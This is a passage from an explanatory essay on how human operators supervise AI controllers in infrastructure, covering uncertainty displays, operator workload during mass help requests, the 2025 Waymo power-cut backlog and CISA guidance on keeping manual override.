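#### The operator interprets the warning correctly

Drivers with the heartbeat display reported less trust as visibility fell, while trust among drivers without it did not change with visibility. This is good evidence that people can interpret several levels of uncertainty. However, displaying an AI's confidence can influence people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence during joint decisions, and the effect continued when they worked alone afterwards. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect.

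Infrastructure operators often can't tell whether a controller's action was the right one, because nobody observes what a different action would have done. An operator who suspects that a confident controller is wrong may therefore start to doubt that suspicion, and may never find out if it was correct. TenneT's GridOptions tool presents evidence for and against several options. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue that this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool, but they do not test the claim.

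Colours and labels also need a clear meaning. DeepThermal's red lacks one, and could make a poorly supported recommendation look urgent. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends involving operators in development. Where that is impractical, it recommends training them to read uncertainty estimates or adding a layer that flags unreliable predictions. It also advises operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high, by triggering a safety barrier instead of waiting. This advice is sensible for a hydrogen leak, where an independent emergency shutdown system backs up the operator, but harder to apply to a cooling plant in a heatwave, because shutting down the cooling is itself dangerous.

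#### There is time to act

Some systems, such as congestion control, can leave a person no time to respond. On a power grid, an overloaded line disconnects after 15 minutes. An operator who needs two and a half minutes to investigate an alarm could do so in that time, but would also need time to find and carry out a remedy.

A rising trend in uncertainty can give the operator time to prepare, as the heartbeat display did for drivers. The operator can respond to moderate uncertainty without taking over, using small steps that are easy to reverse, such as starting a spare pump or asking a colleague to check a sensor.

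#### The operator can do better by hand

Human intervention can worsen performance. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), 27 people with different levels of experience supervised a robot that was exploring on its own. Novices intervened less effectively than experienced participants, and in some scenarios the robot did better when left alone. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 and experts 6.8, so confidence was a poor guide to who should take over.

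Operators compare better with the controller when they know something it cannot measure, such as a road closure or a chiller that is about to return to service. But when a learned controller handles nearly every shift, operators lose the practice they need for emergencies. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode manual skills. Regular periods of manual or conventional control would preserve some of those skills and would show, at least in ordinary conditions, whether operators do better by hand.

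### Sixty requests at once

The five premises describe one operator and one warning, but an event such as a wildfire or a power cut can put many controllers in unfamiliar states at once. Suppose 60 signal controllers send help requests at the same moment, and two operators split them evenly. If each request takes three minutes, each operator settles the last of their 30 requests after $30\times3=90$ minutes. On average, a request is settled 46.5 minutes after it is sent.

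If every queue will block a neighbouring junction within 15 minutes, the operators can settle only ten of the 60 requests in time. Settling all 60 would take 12 operators.

The same two operators could seem more than sufficient in ordinary conditions. If each controller asked for help once every eight hours, at unrelated times, the operators would receive 7.5 requests an hour. Handling them would take 22.5 minutes, or 19% of the operators' combined time. A trial on ordinary days would therefore reveal little about what happens when the requests share a cause.

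Sorting the requests by urgency can help. If only ten of the 60 junctions are urgent and the display shows the time left at each one, the operators can settle those ten in the first 15 minutes. In random order, they would reach fewer than two of them on average by then. All 60 junctions may be equally unfamiliar, so the uncertainty alone may not show which are urgent. This is a strong reason to display the distance to a limit as well.

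A display that groups requests by cause could save operators more time. If it shows that 60 junctions have the same unfamiliar outbound flow, operators can choose one evacuation plan and apply it to all of them. A wrong choice would then affect all 60 junctions, so operators should check a few locations first.

### The San Francisco power cut

A case of this kind involved driverless taxis rather than signal controllers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo taxis stopped mid-ride and disrupted traffic.

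Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but there was a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. The company later directed its cars to pull over and paused the service.

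Waymo's cars flagged their uncertainty, so this was not a silent failure. The problem was that they sent staff too many requests in too short a time. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. The case confirms that a backlog can cause harm, but Waymo does not give the number of requests, the number of staff or the waiting times, so we cannot tell how large the backlog was.

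Waymo responded by giving the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This resembles grouping requests by cause, since one fact about the outage can replace many separate checks. But it may not solve every jam. Some of the taxis were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might have needed to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Signal operators would face the same difficulty when a queue at one junction blocks the exit from another.

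### What CISA and its partners ask for

The December 2025 guidance covers AI in operational technology, the programmable equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. CISA wrote it with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Compliance is voluntary.

In its guidance, CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but recognises that a human may not be enough because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA recommends adding points at which a person can intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from another sensor. Another sensor can expose an error that the controller's own readings hide, which fits the earlier argument for independent checks.

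Operators should also know the states in which the AI can fail, and compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real problems. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses, and teaching them what to do if an output is wrong.

CISA asks for thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system, and for a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Supplier contracts should specify when operators can switch AI features off, and leave that control with them.

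The guidance does not set a maximum number of AI systems per operator or a response deadline, so plants have to work out both. They could run a drill that triggers many flags at once, measure how long the last one goes unanswered, and compare that with the time available before harm occurs.
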